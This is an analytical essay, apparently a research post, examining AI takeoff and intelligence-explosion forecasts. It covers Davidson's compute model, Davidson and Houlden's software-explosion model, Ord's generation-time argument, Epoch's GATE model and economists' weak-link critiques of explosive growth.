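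The model did much worse on software. Davidson assumed that algorithms became twice as efficient every 2.5 years, an improvement of about 32% a year. He called this rate conservative and took it from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. He wrote that faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, it doubles in less than eight months.

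*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the error to Cotra's main source, a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already used up the simple improvements. The retrospective also reports that John Crox checked Davidson's inputs in 2025. Davidson and Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figures, based on Epoch's data, showed 10.7-fold growth.

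If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes a little over seven years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold a year it takes less than four, even before AI does much of the research. This comparison assumes the gap is still four orders of magnitude, which nobody has measured. If effective compute grows faster than Davidson expected but AI's abilities don't improve correspondingly faster, each order of magnitude adds less capability than he thought, and the gap is larger.

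Estimates of software progress also differ in what they measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. Matching a level that someone else has already reached is easier than reaching a new one, so these figures can't simply replace Davidson's.

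Software progress may also depend on hardware. In response to the original report, the reviewer had warned that better algorithms often help more in larger training runs, so multiplying software efficiency by computation understates progress. The reviewer calculated from measurements of two types of neural network that the benefit of a single design change could be about 150 times greater at 10³⁶ operations than at 10²⁴. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper's argument that a few such algorithms account for most of the apparent progress in the initial training of language models. If that is right, software will keep improving quickly while training runs keep growing, but may slow if growth in the supply of chips does.

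Some of the extra speed can't last because it comes from longer training runs, which Davidson ignored. The length of runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. Its central estimate is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 10.7-fold a year to about 7.6-fold, still twice what Davidson expected.

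The compute needed for full automation mattered more than any other parameter in Davidson's sensitivity analysis, including the gap, and later evidence has not settled its value. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends the general approach behind this figure, arguing that keeping only the most plausible of Cotra's comparisons with biology barely changes her estimate. But Crox's updated inputs move the model's date for full automation from the 2040s to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead infers the effective compute needed to automate coding from how much AI already speeds up research and how much revenue it earns.

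A lower requirement would shorten takeoff as well as bring it forward, because it limits the size of the gap. When Davidson reran the model with a median requirement of 10³¹ operations and kept his slow estimate of software progress, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

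## Whether omitted accelerants defeat the upper-bound reading

Davidson's 2023 model includes investors, chip designers and partly automated workforces, any of which could make its takeoff slower than the real one. The best candidates for an upper bound on takeoff speed should be models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development by improving AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Most of these models start when AI has fully automated AI research, and none of them includes delays for safety tests or legal advice.

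These models can be treated as upper bounds only if everything they leave out is a friction and neither their parameter values nor their equations make progress too slow.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the moment when an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They then calculate how far AI advances with no additional hardware.

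The results depend mainly on three parameters. The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. It is far less than 900, because researchers duplicate work and must share computers for experiments. A simple economic model gives a speed-up of 15, and estimates based on surveys of human AI researchers run from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements before the AI researchers start.

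The returns to software research, r, are how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They raised it to 4, since better software also makes AI more capable and the measurement missed improvements made after initial training. Then they lowered it to 1.2 because hardware would no longer be growing and further improvements would be harder to find. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

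The distance to the limit is how much software can still improve. They estimate it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

A fourth parameter, p, matters less. It determines how much extra research labour speeds up progress immediately. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress about 23% faster. The model then calculates how long each doubling of software takes from the one before:

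next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above one, the exponent is negative, so the next doubling is quicker. After every doubling, r falls by the same small amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. They assume that hardware and software have contributed equally to recent progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. Because these results are speeds, not durations, treating one as an upper bound means claiming that AI will not advance further in a year than it does in the model.

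### One run with the median values

Software has recently been doubling about every three months on their measure, so an initial eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the exponent is −0.05, and the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. The median distance to the limit is 11 years of overall progress. That is 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings, so r falls by about 0.014 with each doubling.

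| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | r | Days until the next doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7.7 | 0.86 | 10.0 |
| 35 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17.0 |

The acceleration is mild, and it ends in the fifth month, when r drops below one. After a year, software has doubled about 35 times instead of the usual four, which is equivalent to about 4.4 years of overall AI progress. Most of this comes from the initial jump. If software had kept doubling every 11.4 days, it would have doubled 32 times in the year, equivalent to four years of progress.

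The result depends heavily on the starting value of r. At 0.6, software doubles 12 times in the year, which amounts to 1.5 years of progress. At 2.4, it doubles about 82 times, which amounts to just over ten years of progress and is close to the limit.

### Omissions in both directions

The model leaves out some things that would make progress slower and others that would make it faster.

| Left out of the model | Makes the modelled explosion |
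| --- | --- |
| Pauses to understand the AI, make it safe or assess legal risk | Too fast |
| Computing power spent on generating high-quality data | Too fast |
| Current methods failing soon after full automation | Too fast |
| Growth in computing hardware | Too slow |
| A radically new way of building AI | Too slow |

Davidson and Houlden call fixed hardware "obviously a conservative assumption". By their accounting, hardware growth at its recent pace would directly add half a year of progress to every year. It would also speed up software research. In reply to a reader, Davidson estimated that tripling the available computing power would make the explosion two or three times as fast, but wouldn't add many more years' worth of progress in total.

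AI could also speed up the growth of hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They think the software loop alone has about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress. Adding chip design raises the chance to about 75%, and adding chip production as well raises it to about 90%. These figures set aside obstacles such as regulation and war. The two hardware loops could raise effective compute by about 11 orders of magnitude on top of what software can do, even without energy from space.

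But the hardware loops are slow. At recent growth rates, it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, and new factories take several years to build. Omitting these loops therefore makes little difference to a forecast of the first six months, but it matters much more if the software explosion ends early and takeoff lasts several years.

Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out paradigm shifts, which could affect progress at any time. Superhuman AI might discover a way of building AI that draws little on current methods, or current methods might reach a dead end just after AI takes over the research. They conclude that the model understates the chances of both very large and very small intelligence explosions.

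Some assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power at exactly one. If the true value is lower, fixed hardware limits the speed of research, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains using the example of ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. At that elasticity, if labour and computing power have equal weight, research can become at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. If the elasticity is above one, there is no such limit and the model may underestimate the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated an elasticity above one in their baseline model but below one in a version based on frontier experiments.

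Modellers can identify an omission and still easily misjudge which way it biases the result. The main version of Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out the period in which weaker AI gradually speeds up research. They expected this to make the explosion look too large, because weaker AI would already have used up easy improvements. But when they modelled that period, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They had allowed for the omission in the main version by choosing lower returns and a nearer limit. Removing those allowances in the new version presumably outweighed the effect of weaker AI using up easy improvements.

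The premise about parameter values is also hard to defend, because the fast end of the results depends on a guess about the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI will start out two to six orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. They list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do, such as better data and closer coordination between copies. At the high end these add up to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because the total seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. After a reader questioned the range, Davidson reran the model with 16 instead of 10, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in under four months rose from about zero to about 10%. Someone who had treated the original fast end as an upper bound would have ruled out this outcome, even though it has a substantial chance under one plausible change to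 the model.

### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter generations

Many models of this kind measure AI progress only by efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. AI researchers could also make AI more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines the two. He therefore calls efficiency-only models "something of a lower bound on what might happen", which is the opposite of the upper-bound reading.

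This applies less to Davidson and Houlden, who doubled their estimate of r to account for better capabilities. But they converted better AI into an equivalent number of extra copies, and the example of Alec Radford and the first-year students suggests that this may not work for large improvements.

Ord also shows that these models can predict a takeoff that is far too fast, for a different reason. The usual equations treat each improvement in AI as immediately available for making the next one. In reality, each round of AI building better AI takes time, which Ord calls the generation time.

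Suppose the first generation takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times (6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 12 months, so infinitely many generations fit into one year. Capability then goes to infinity even if each generation adds the same small amount.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), the total time grows without limit.

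The difference can be large even when generations are short. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If AI can put its improvements to use only ten times a year, and A rises by 0.1 × A² each time, A is about 6 after a year.

Hardly anyone expects progress to become literally infinite, and Davidson and Houlden prevent this by putting a limit on software. Ord thinks a minimum generation time may slow progress well before AI reaches such a limit. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing better initial training for a new model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until generations could get no shorter, then continue at a constant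 high growth rate, and finally level off.

The minimum could be quite low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI might keep shortening them. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model that allows for the time needed to retrain AI, and their results barely changed.

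Ruling out infinitely fast progress does not give a useful upper bound on its speed. A minimum generation time limits how many generations fit into a year, but not how much each one improves on the last. Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year.

### When AI can do only part of the research

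Ord's lower-bound argument applies to models in which AI can already do all the work of AI research. From that point, the option to become more intelligent can't slow AI progress. Before then, greater efficiency may not help much, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

Karthik Tadepalli models this earlier period in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He finds that progress can keep accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, and that rapid gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other.

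Suppose AI keeps becoming more efficient but never learns to do more than half of all research tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61, total research output can rise at most about sixfold, even if all human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose instead that AI learns to do more and more tasks but doesn't become more efficient. The company then has to spread the same computing power, and so the same amount of AI labour, across more tasks, and diminishing returns eventually slow progress down.

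Tadepalli turns each condition into a rate of return that has to exceed one. For efficiency, he estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just enough for acceleration.

He measures capability with METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. He attributes a little under half of their growth to software. He estimates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

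Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes the past. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

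This exposes a friction that a model with only one measure of software can miss. If efficiency and capability improve at different rates, the slower one eventually determines whether progress accelerates. But Tadepalli's result is not an upper bound either. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also leaves out AI with better research judgment than any human and the automation of all research tasks, either of which could make an explosion more likely. And his conditions concern whether acceleration continues in the long run, so progress could still be very fast for a while in draws where they fail.

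### A bound relative to named omissions

The premise that everything left out is a friction is false. Davidson and Houlden's model, as they acknowledge, leaves out growth in hardware, which would speed up takeoff. The premise about parameter values has not been refuted, but nobody can currently establish it because estimates of the limits of software and of efficiency progress vary so widely. The evidence on the equations is mixed, since ignoring generation time makes the modelled takeoff too fast, while treating greater intelligence as extra copies may make it too slow.

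The omitted frictions may well outweigh the omitted accelerants, but that wouldn't make the model's forecast an upper bound. If the company in the median run stopped all research for six months, it would lose about two years' worth of progress in the first year, much more than the half year that hardware growth would directly add. But counting that loss requires a forecast that the pause will happen, and an upper bound has to hold even if it doesn't.

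The estimate is still an upper bound, but only relative to a specific set of omissions. If hardware stays fixed, AI keeps improving by recent methods, and the equations and median parameter values are right, the first year brings at most about 4.4 years of progress, and pauses for safety testing or legal review can only reduce that.

Even this modest claim depends on the assumption about hardware. If a company waits a year before letting AI take over its research but keeps buying chips, takeoff starts later and with more hardware, so it could be shorter.

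Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast "absent a major paradigm shift". The last claim follows almost directly from their estimate of how far software can improve. If at most 16 years' worth of improvement remains, software alone can never produce 30 years of progress, let alone in one year. Treating 30 as an upper bound therefore assumes that their estimate is right, that hardware stays fixed and that no new paradigm appears.

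## Epoch's GATE model as a test of the conditional-forecast reading

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, models how AI could automate the world economy. In its default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and grows by 23% in 2027. Actual investment was nowhere close to that, and hardly anyone expects such growth. Epoch calls the model's outputs conditional forecasts, which might explain how they can look so wrong even if the model is correct.

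### How investment turns into growth

Each year in GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, and research into better hardware and software. Spending on hardware and research raises effective compute, which the planner splits between training more capable AI and running existing AI.

In *GATE*, training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, the share starts at 10%, begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Letting AI work longer on a problem can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training compute, so automation happens sooner.

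Running AI supplies "digital workers". Their number on any task is the computation devoted to the task divided by the computation needed to match one person. The hardest tasks need about a billion times as much as the easiest. Digital and human workers together produce output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital, and A is the level of all non-AI technology, which the model holds constant. T combines all labour tasks using a CES function with ρ = −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so every task is essential. Higher output pays for more investment, which in turn raises output.

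These equations put a ceiling on what partial automation can achieve. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for every task it can do, while ordinary capital stays fixed. Compared with an economy in which AI does nothing, output can rise at most by these multiples:

| Share of tasks automated | If workers move to the remaining tasks | If workers cannot move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
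| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

Both ceilings rise without limit as the share approaches 100%. This helps explain why growth in GATE becomes very fast near full automation even when workers can't change jobs.

GATE's planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over 160 years, with later consumption counting for less. It knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, so it buys huge numbers of chips years before they pay for themselves.

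Expanding quickly is expensive, however. With the default settings, doubling the stock of chips in one year costs ten times what it would if the industry could expand smoothly. Adding five times as many chips as already exist costs about 180 times as much as doubling the stock. The planner pays anyway because the reward is so large. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's developers, point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation.

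### What Epoch says the results mean

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that GATE's predictions depend on the assumed equations and parameter values and are not Epoch's own forecasts. Epoch considers GATE most useful for showing the general pattern of AI automation, and calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". Some results may not even follow from the assumptions, because a computer searches for the planner's best plan by trial and improvement and fails to find it for some settings. Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

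Elsewhere Epoch goes beyond a conditional forecast and makes a claim about the real world. The launch announcement for *GATE* describes the results as a qualitative picture of dynamics "that we are likely to see play out in AI". The technical paper says that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if key markets turn out to be competitive. But it also makes a version of the critics' argument that the model is biased, warning of a possible "substantial upward bias" because the planner counts every benefit of research, while real companies capture only part of that benefit and so invest less.

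Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating somewhere between 50% and 70%. They call the 23% figure for 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible".

### Three optional frictions

To make the results less extreme, Epoch built three frictions that users can switch on.

The research-spillover friction makes the planner underestimate the returns to hardware and software research. When Potlogea and Ho set the underestimate at a factor of ten, the model's AI investment in 2025 barely changed. This may be because the friction applies only to research, while the planner still sees the full value of buying chips.

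The investor-uncertainty friction makes the planner doubt that full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho assumed a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do all of them. The investor-uncertainty and spillover frictions together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

The labour friction prevents workers from ever changing tasks. With all three frictions switched on, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

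This is a weaker test of the model than it seems. Under the uncertainty friction, the optimists always turn out to be right, because the model sets the true limit on automation at the highest one that investors consider possible. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, investors rule out the pessimistic case and become certain of full automation, so they have no doubts left by the 40% mark, where growth is 12%. The friction therefore shows only what happens when investors hesitate and their doubts turn out to be wrong.

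The high cost of expanding quickly also limits the effect of lower investment. When the planner expands the stock of chips very quickly, costs rise roughly with the fourth power of the expansion. If all the money went on chips, cutting spending from 24% of output to 15% would then reduce purchases of new chips by only about 11%.

The 12% figure is the growth rate at one stage of automation. We also can't infer from it how long takeoff lasts, because the frictions might have delayed that stage by one year or by ten.

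### GATE against 2025 and 2026

GATE's default growth figure for 2027 is about 20 percentage points above the forecasts from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. The IMF's October 2026 outlook put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Hou Xintong's report for Yicai (2026). In December the OECD forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) also gives the OECD's estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively.

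The gap in investment is larger still. Epoch's starting values for the model imply that the world spent about $200 billion on AI computing in 2024 and another $100 billion or so on hardware and software research. Even on the generous assumption that all of this grew fourfold in 2025, as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing, the total would be only $1.2 trillion, or about 1% of world output. Another fourfold increase would bring the total for 2026 to just under $5 trillion. The planner's $25 trillion is about 600 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

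The planner's AI budget would also be hard to finance, because it would use up nearly all of the world's gross savings, which Epoch puts at about 27% of output. In the model, much of the money for AI comes from cutting investment in ordinary capital.

Comparing dollars does exaggerate how far the real world has fallen behind the planner in computing power. Because building quickly is so expensive in GATE, a twentieth of the money buys far more than a twentieth of the chips.

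### What the mismatch shows

The simplest explanation is that an assumption failed. No planner runs the world economy, investors can't see 160 years ahead, and companies don't capture all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI similarly says in its documentation that investment early in a run can differ greatly from actual investment because the model calculates the best possible allocation.

But these failed assumptions seem to explain only part of the miss. Even after Potlogea and Ho made investors uncertain and reduced the returns they expect from research, AI investment in the model was about 15% of output. The real figure for 2025 was about 1% even on the generous assumption above, so the model's figure is still more than ten times too high. Potlogea and Ho list other possible causes, including fear of future regulation or taxes and people's tendency to assume that things will stay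 normal, but they concede that they can't identify the main one.

Another possibility is that the conditional forecast itself is wrong, and even a well-informed planner would invest far less. In its launch announcement, Epoch called the size of the initial investment unrealistic and attributed it to the model's limitations. One limitation is that the model assumes AI can take over every kind of work without additional equipment such as robots. If automating physical work takes decades of building robots, buying $25 trillion of chips in 2025 would be a waste.

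The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin make a similar argument about growth in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell supposes that AI able to do all non-physical work arrives immediately, and that about a quarter of work can be done remotely and so could be automated without new machines. Even then, he argues, growth above 20% would require AI to take over practically all of that work by 2027, because there is too little time for higher output to pay for new capital. He is objecting to the conditional forecast, since he grants that the technology arrives but denies that the growth would follow so soon.

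Epoch counts GATE's equations among the model's assumptions, which makes this kind of error hard to establish. If every equation is an assumption, the only thing that can count against the forecast is a mistake in solving the equations, not an observation about the economy. It is more useful to treat perfect foresight as an assumption, since nobody believes it holds, and to treat the equations for automation and production as claims about the economy that can be false.

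Potlogea and Ho partly favour a third explanation, that the world is investing too little. They think GATE's results should move people at least somewhat towards this view. The planner's budget is a calculation of what would be best for consumers, and people often fail to do what would be best, so low actual investment doesn't refute it.

Low investment isn't evidence for it either. The model's conclusion that the world should invest vastly more holds only if the model is right about what the investment would buy, and investors with a lot of money at stake have so far acted as if it would buy much less. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Epoch AI also published a review of the model by an economist who doubts that the world spends too little on AI research. Although companies don't capture all the benefits of that research, they also don't bear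 all its risks, such as losing control of weapons.

The three explanations can all be partly true, and the data can't yet separate them. But the frictions Epoch tested are too weak to explain most of the gap, so anyone who uses GATE's numbers has to believe either that the model overstates what AI investment can achieve or that the world is missing an enormous opportunity.

As a conditional forecast, the 23% figure will also remain untested. It depends on investment that did not happen, so growth of 3% in 2027 wouldn't refute it. A better test would replace the planner's choices with actual investment in 2025 and 2026, then compare the growth the rest of the model predicts with actual growth. Benzell asked for something similar before Epoch released GATE. He wanted users to be able to set the savings rate themselves, because the planner's choice of rate influences the results so much.

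### Adding frictions until the answer looks right

Epoch could have made GATE's early results match reality by adding more frictions. But Potlogea and Ho worry that the more frictions they add, the more they force the model to produce a result they want, so the three frictions are off by default.

The worry is reasonable, because many combinations of frictions could bring growth in 2027 down to 3% but give different forecasts for 2035. If investors are holding back out of uncertainty, growth could jump once the returns to AI are clear, whereas a shortage of robots might make growth rise slowly for decades. A sensible figure for 2027 wouldn't show which combination is right.

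But leaving a friction out also means choosing a value for it, zero, which is often one of the least plausible. For example, with research spillovers switched off, GATE's planner responds to every benefit of research, although Epoch knows that real companies don't.

Fitting a model to data is also fine. Epoch chose GATE's initial share of automated tasks so that the model's spending on running AI would match actual spending. It based the rate at which AI hardware wears out on failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer. The second method is safer because the people studying chip failures weren't trying to produce a particular growth rate. If modellers set each friction from separate evidence of this kind and the model then matched actual investment, the match would be some evidence for the model. But GATE has no default beliefs for investor uncertainty, so users have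 to make them up.

A modeller can also force a result by limiting which settings users may try. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. He thinks a model should at least allow for takeoff not happening. Epoch partly answers this by letting users specify that investors expect AI never to automate more than, say, 80% of tasks. But Epoch says that if this limit is high enough, it usually makes little difference to results before automation reaches it.

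Interest rates and share prices might provide an independent check. They reflect what investors expect, so a model that predicted them could be proved wrong long before 2027. GATE can't predict them because it has a planner instead of markets. Epoch lists a version with markets among its priorities for future work.

### Too fast for economists, too slow for some AI researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thinks its takeoff is much too slow. When he ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He called some of the assumptions "fatal" because they in effect ignore AI that is faster or better than people. He had spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't sure whether different settings could fix the problem.

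The equations support much of his complaint. Research in GATE depends on how much money the planner spends on it, and doubling the money speeds up progress by only about 10%. Automating AI research therefore speeds up AI progress only indirectly, by making the economy richer. After full automation, the planner stops training AI altogether, because AI that can do more than people has no value in the model.

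GATE also limits total software improvement to a factor of 10,000 by default. These four orders of magnitude fall below the range of 6 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden considered. GATE starts with software efficiency growing 70% a year, while Epoch now estimates that it triples each year.

The economist who reviewed GATE praised its treatment of bottlenecks and physical limits, but objected that it keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. In reality, AI might first make experienced workers more productive by doing their routine tasks, and later replace or even supervise them. The reviewer thought many of the model's qualitative predictions, which Epoch asks readers to rely on more than the numbers, might not hold if the elasticity could change over time.

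Benzell and Fradkin add that GATE applies the same elasticity to every pair of tasks. Benzell argues that even if most pairs of tasks are easy to substitute, a few tasks that nothing can replace are enough to hold back the economy. Both also think GATE is too cautious in holding non-AI technology constant, since output grows rapidly in the model while factories and machines remain only as efficient as they were in 2025.

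Being criticized as both too fast and too slow doesn't make a model more likely to be right, though Potlogea and Ho cite such criticism as one reason to take GATE's results seriously. The economists object mainly to growth in the next few years, which the planner's investment makes implausibly fast. Greenblatt objects mainly to how slowly takeoff proceeds as AI approaches and passes human ability. Both could be right, in which case GATE's forecast for 2027 is far too high, and its takeoff starts too early and lasts too long.

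Potlogea and Ho think the model makes it hard to be confident that explosive growth is impossible, and equally hard to be confident that it will happen. Growth is still fast with each of their three frictions, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on perfect foresight or on workers changing jobs easily. But AI eventually learns to do every task in each of those runs, so they don't test that assumption.

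## The economists' case for bias: tasks that cannot be automated hold back the rest

Many macroeconomists doubt that AI will soon learn to do every task. They argue that until it does, the work left to people will hold growth down, however cheap everything else becomes. The argument has five steps:

1. Production needs many different tasks, and more of one makes up poorly for less of another.
2. AI will do some tasks well long before it can do others.
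3. Output therefore depends more and more on the tasks AI can't do, which improve slowly because people improve slowly.
4. In takeoff models, AI takes over those remaining tasks much faster than machines have taken over work in the past.
5. The growth rates in those models are therefore too high if anyone reads them as predictions.

Economists call tasks that are essential and hard to replace weak links. The idea draws heavily on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

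Much of the argument's appeal comes from history. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet came into use. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known small estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI, and he expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6%. Experiments with AI assistants suggested savings of about 27% of labour costs, which is about 14% of total costs. The gain is then

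0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the whole decade. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, and it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same framework as Acemoglu but interpreted the evidence on its inputs differently. They got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Getting that result by changing only the share of tasks would require assuming that AI affects nearly half of all work within ten years.

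This formula leaves out the elasticity of substitution because, when cost savings are small, the gain is approximately the affected share of costs times the saving, however easily one task can substitute for another. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore small because he expects firms to automate little and save modestly, and weak links barely affect it.

The formula also leaves out AI that speeds up its own development. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that most economists who study AI's impact ignore this possibility, while most work on explosive growth omits the practical constraints of running an AI lab. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff could accept Acemoglu's arithmetic but reject all of his inputs.

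### What free software would add to GDP

Weak links matter much more when AI makes some tasks almost free. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the extreme case in which machines supply unlimited amounts of some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP today, GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, the exponent is one, and unlimited free software multiplies GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. People would use far more software, but they would still need as much food, housing and nursing care, which would be no easier to produce.

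If all cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, the same formula implies that unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP by only about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same gain from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2.

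Readers can easily conclude too much from these calculations. "Nothing else changes" means that the people who used to do cognitive work don't move to other jobs, and that nobody uses the extra output to build more machines. The software example also covers only the tasks that software does now. If cheap software let machines drive lorries or run experiments, s would be much larger than 2%.

### What automation did after 1950

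Jones and Tonetti's main contribution is to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, along with everything else that raises productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly

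1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

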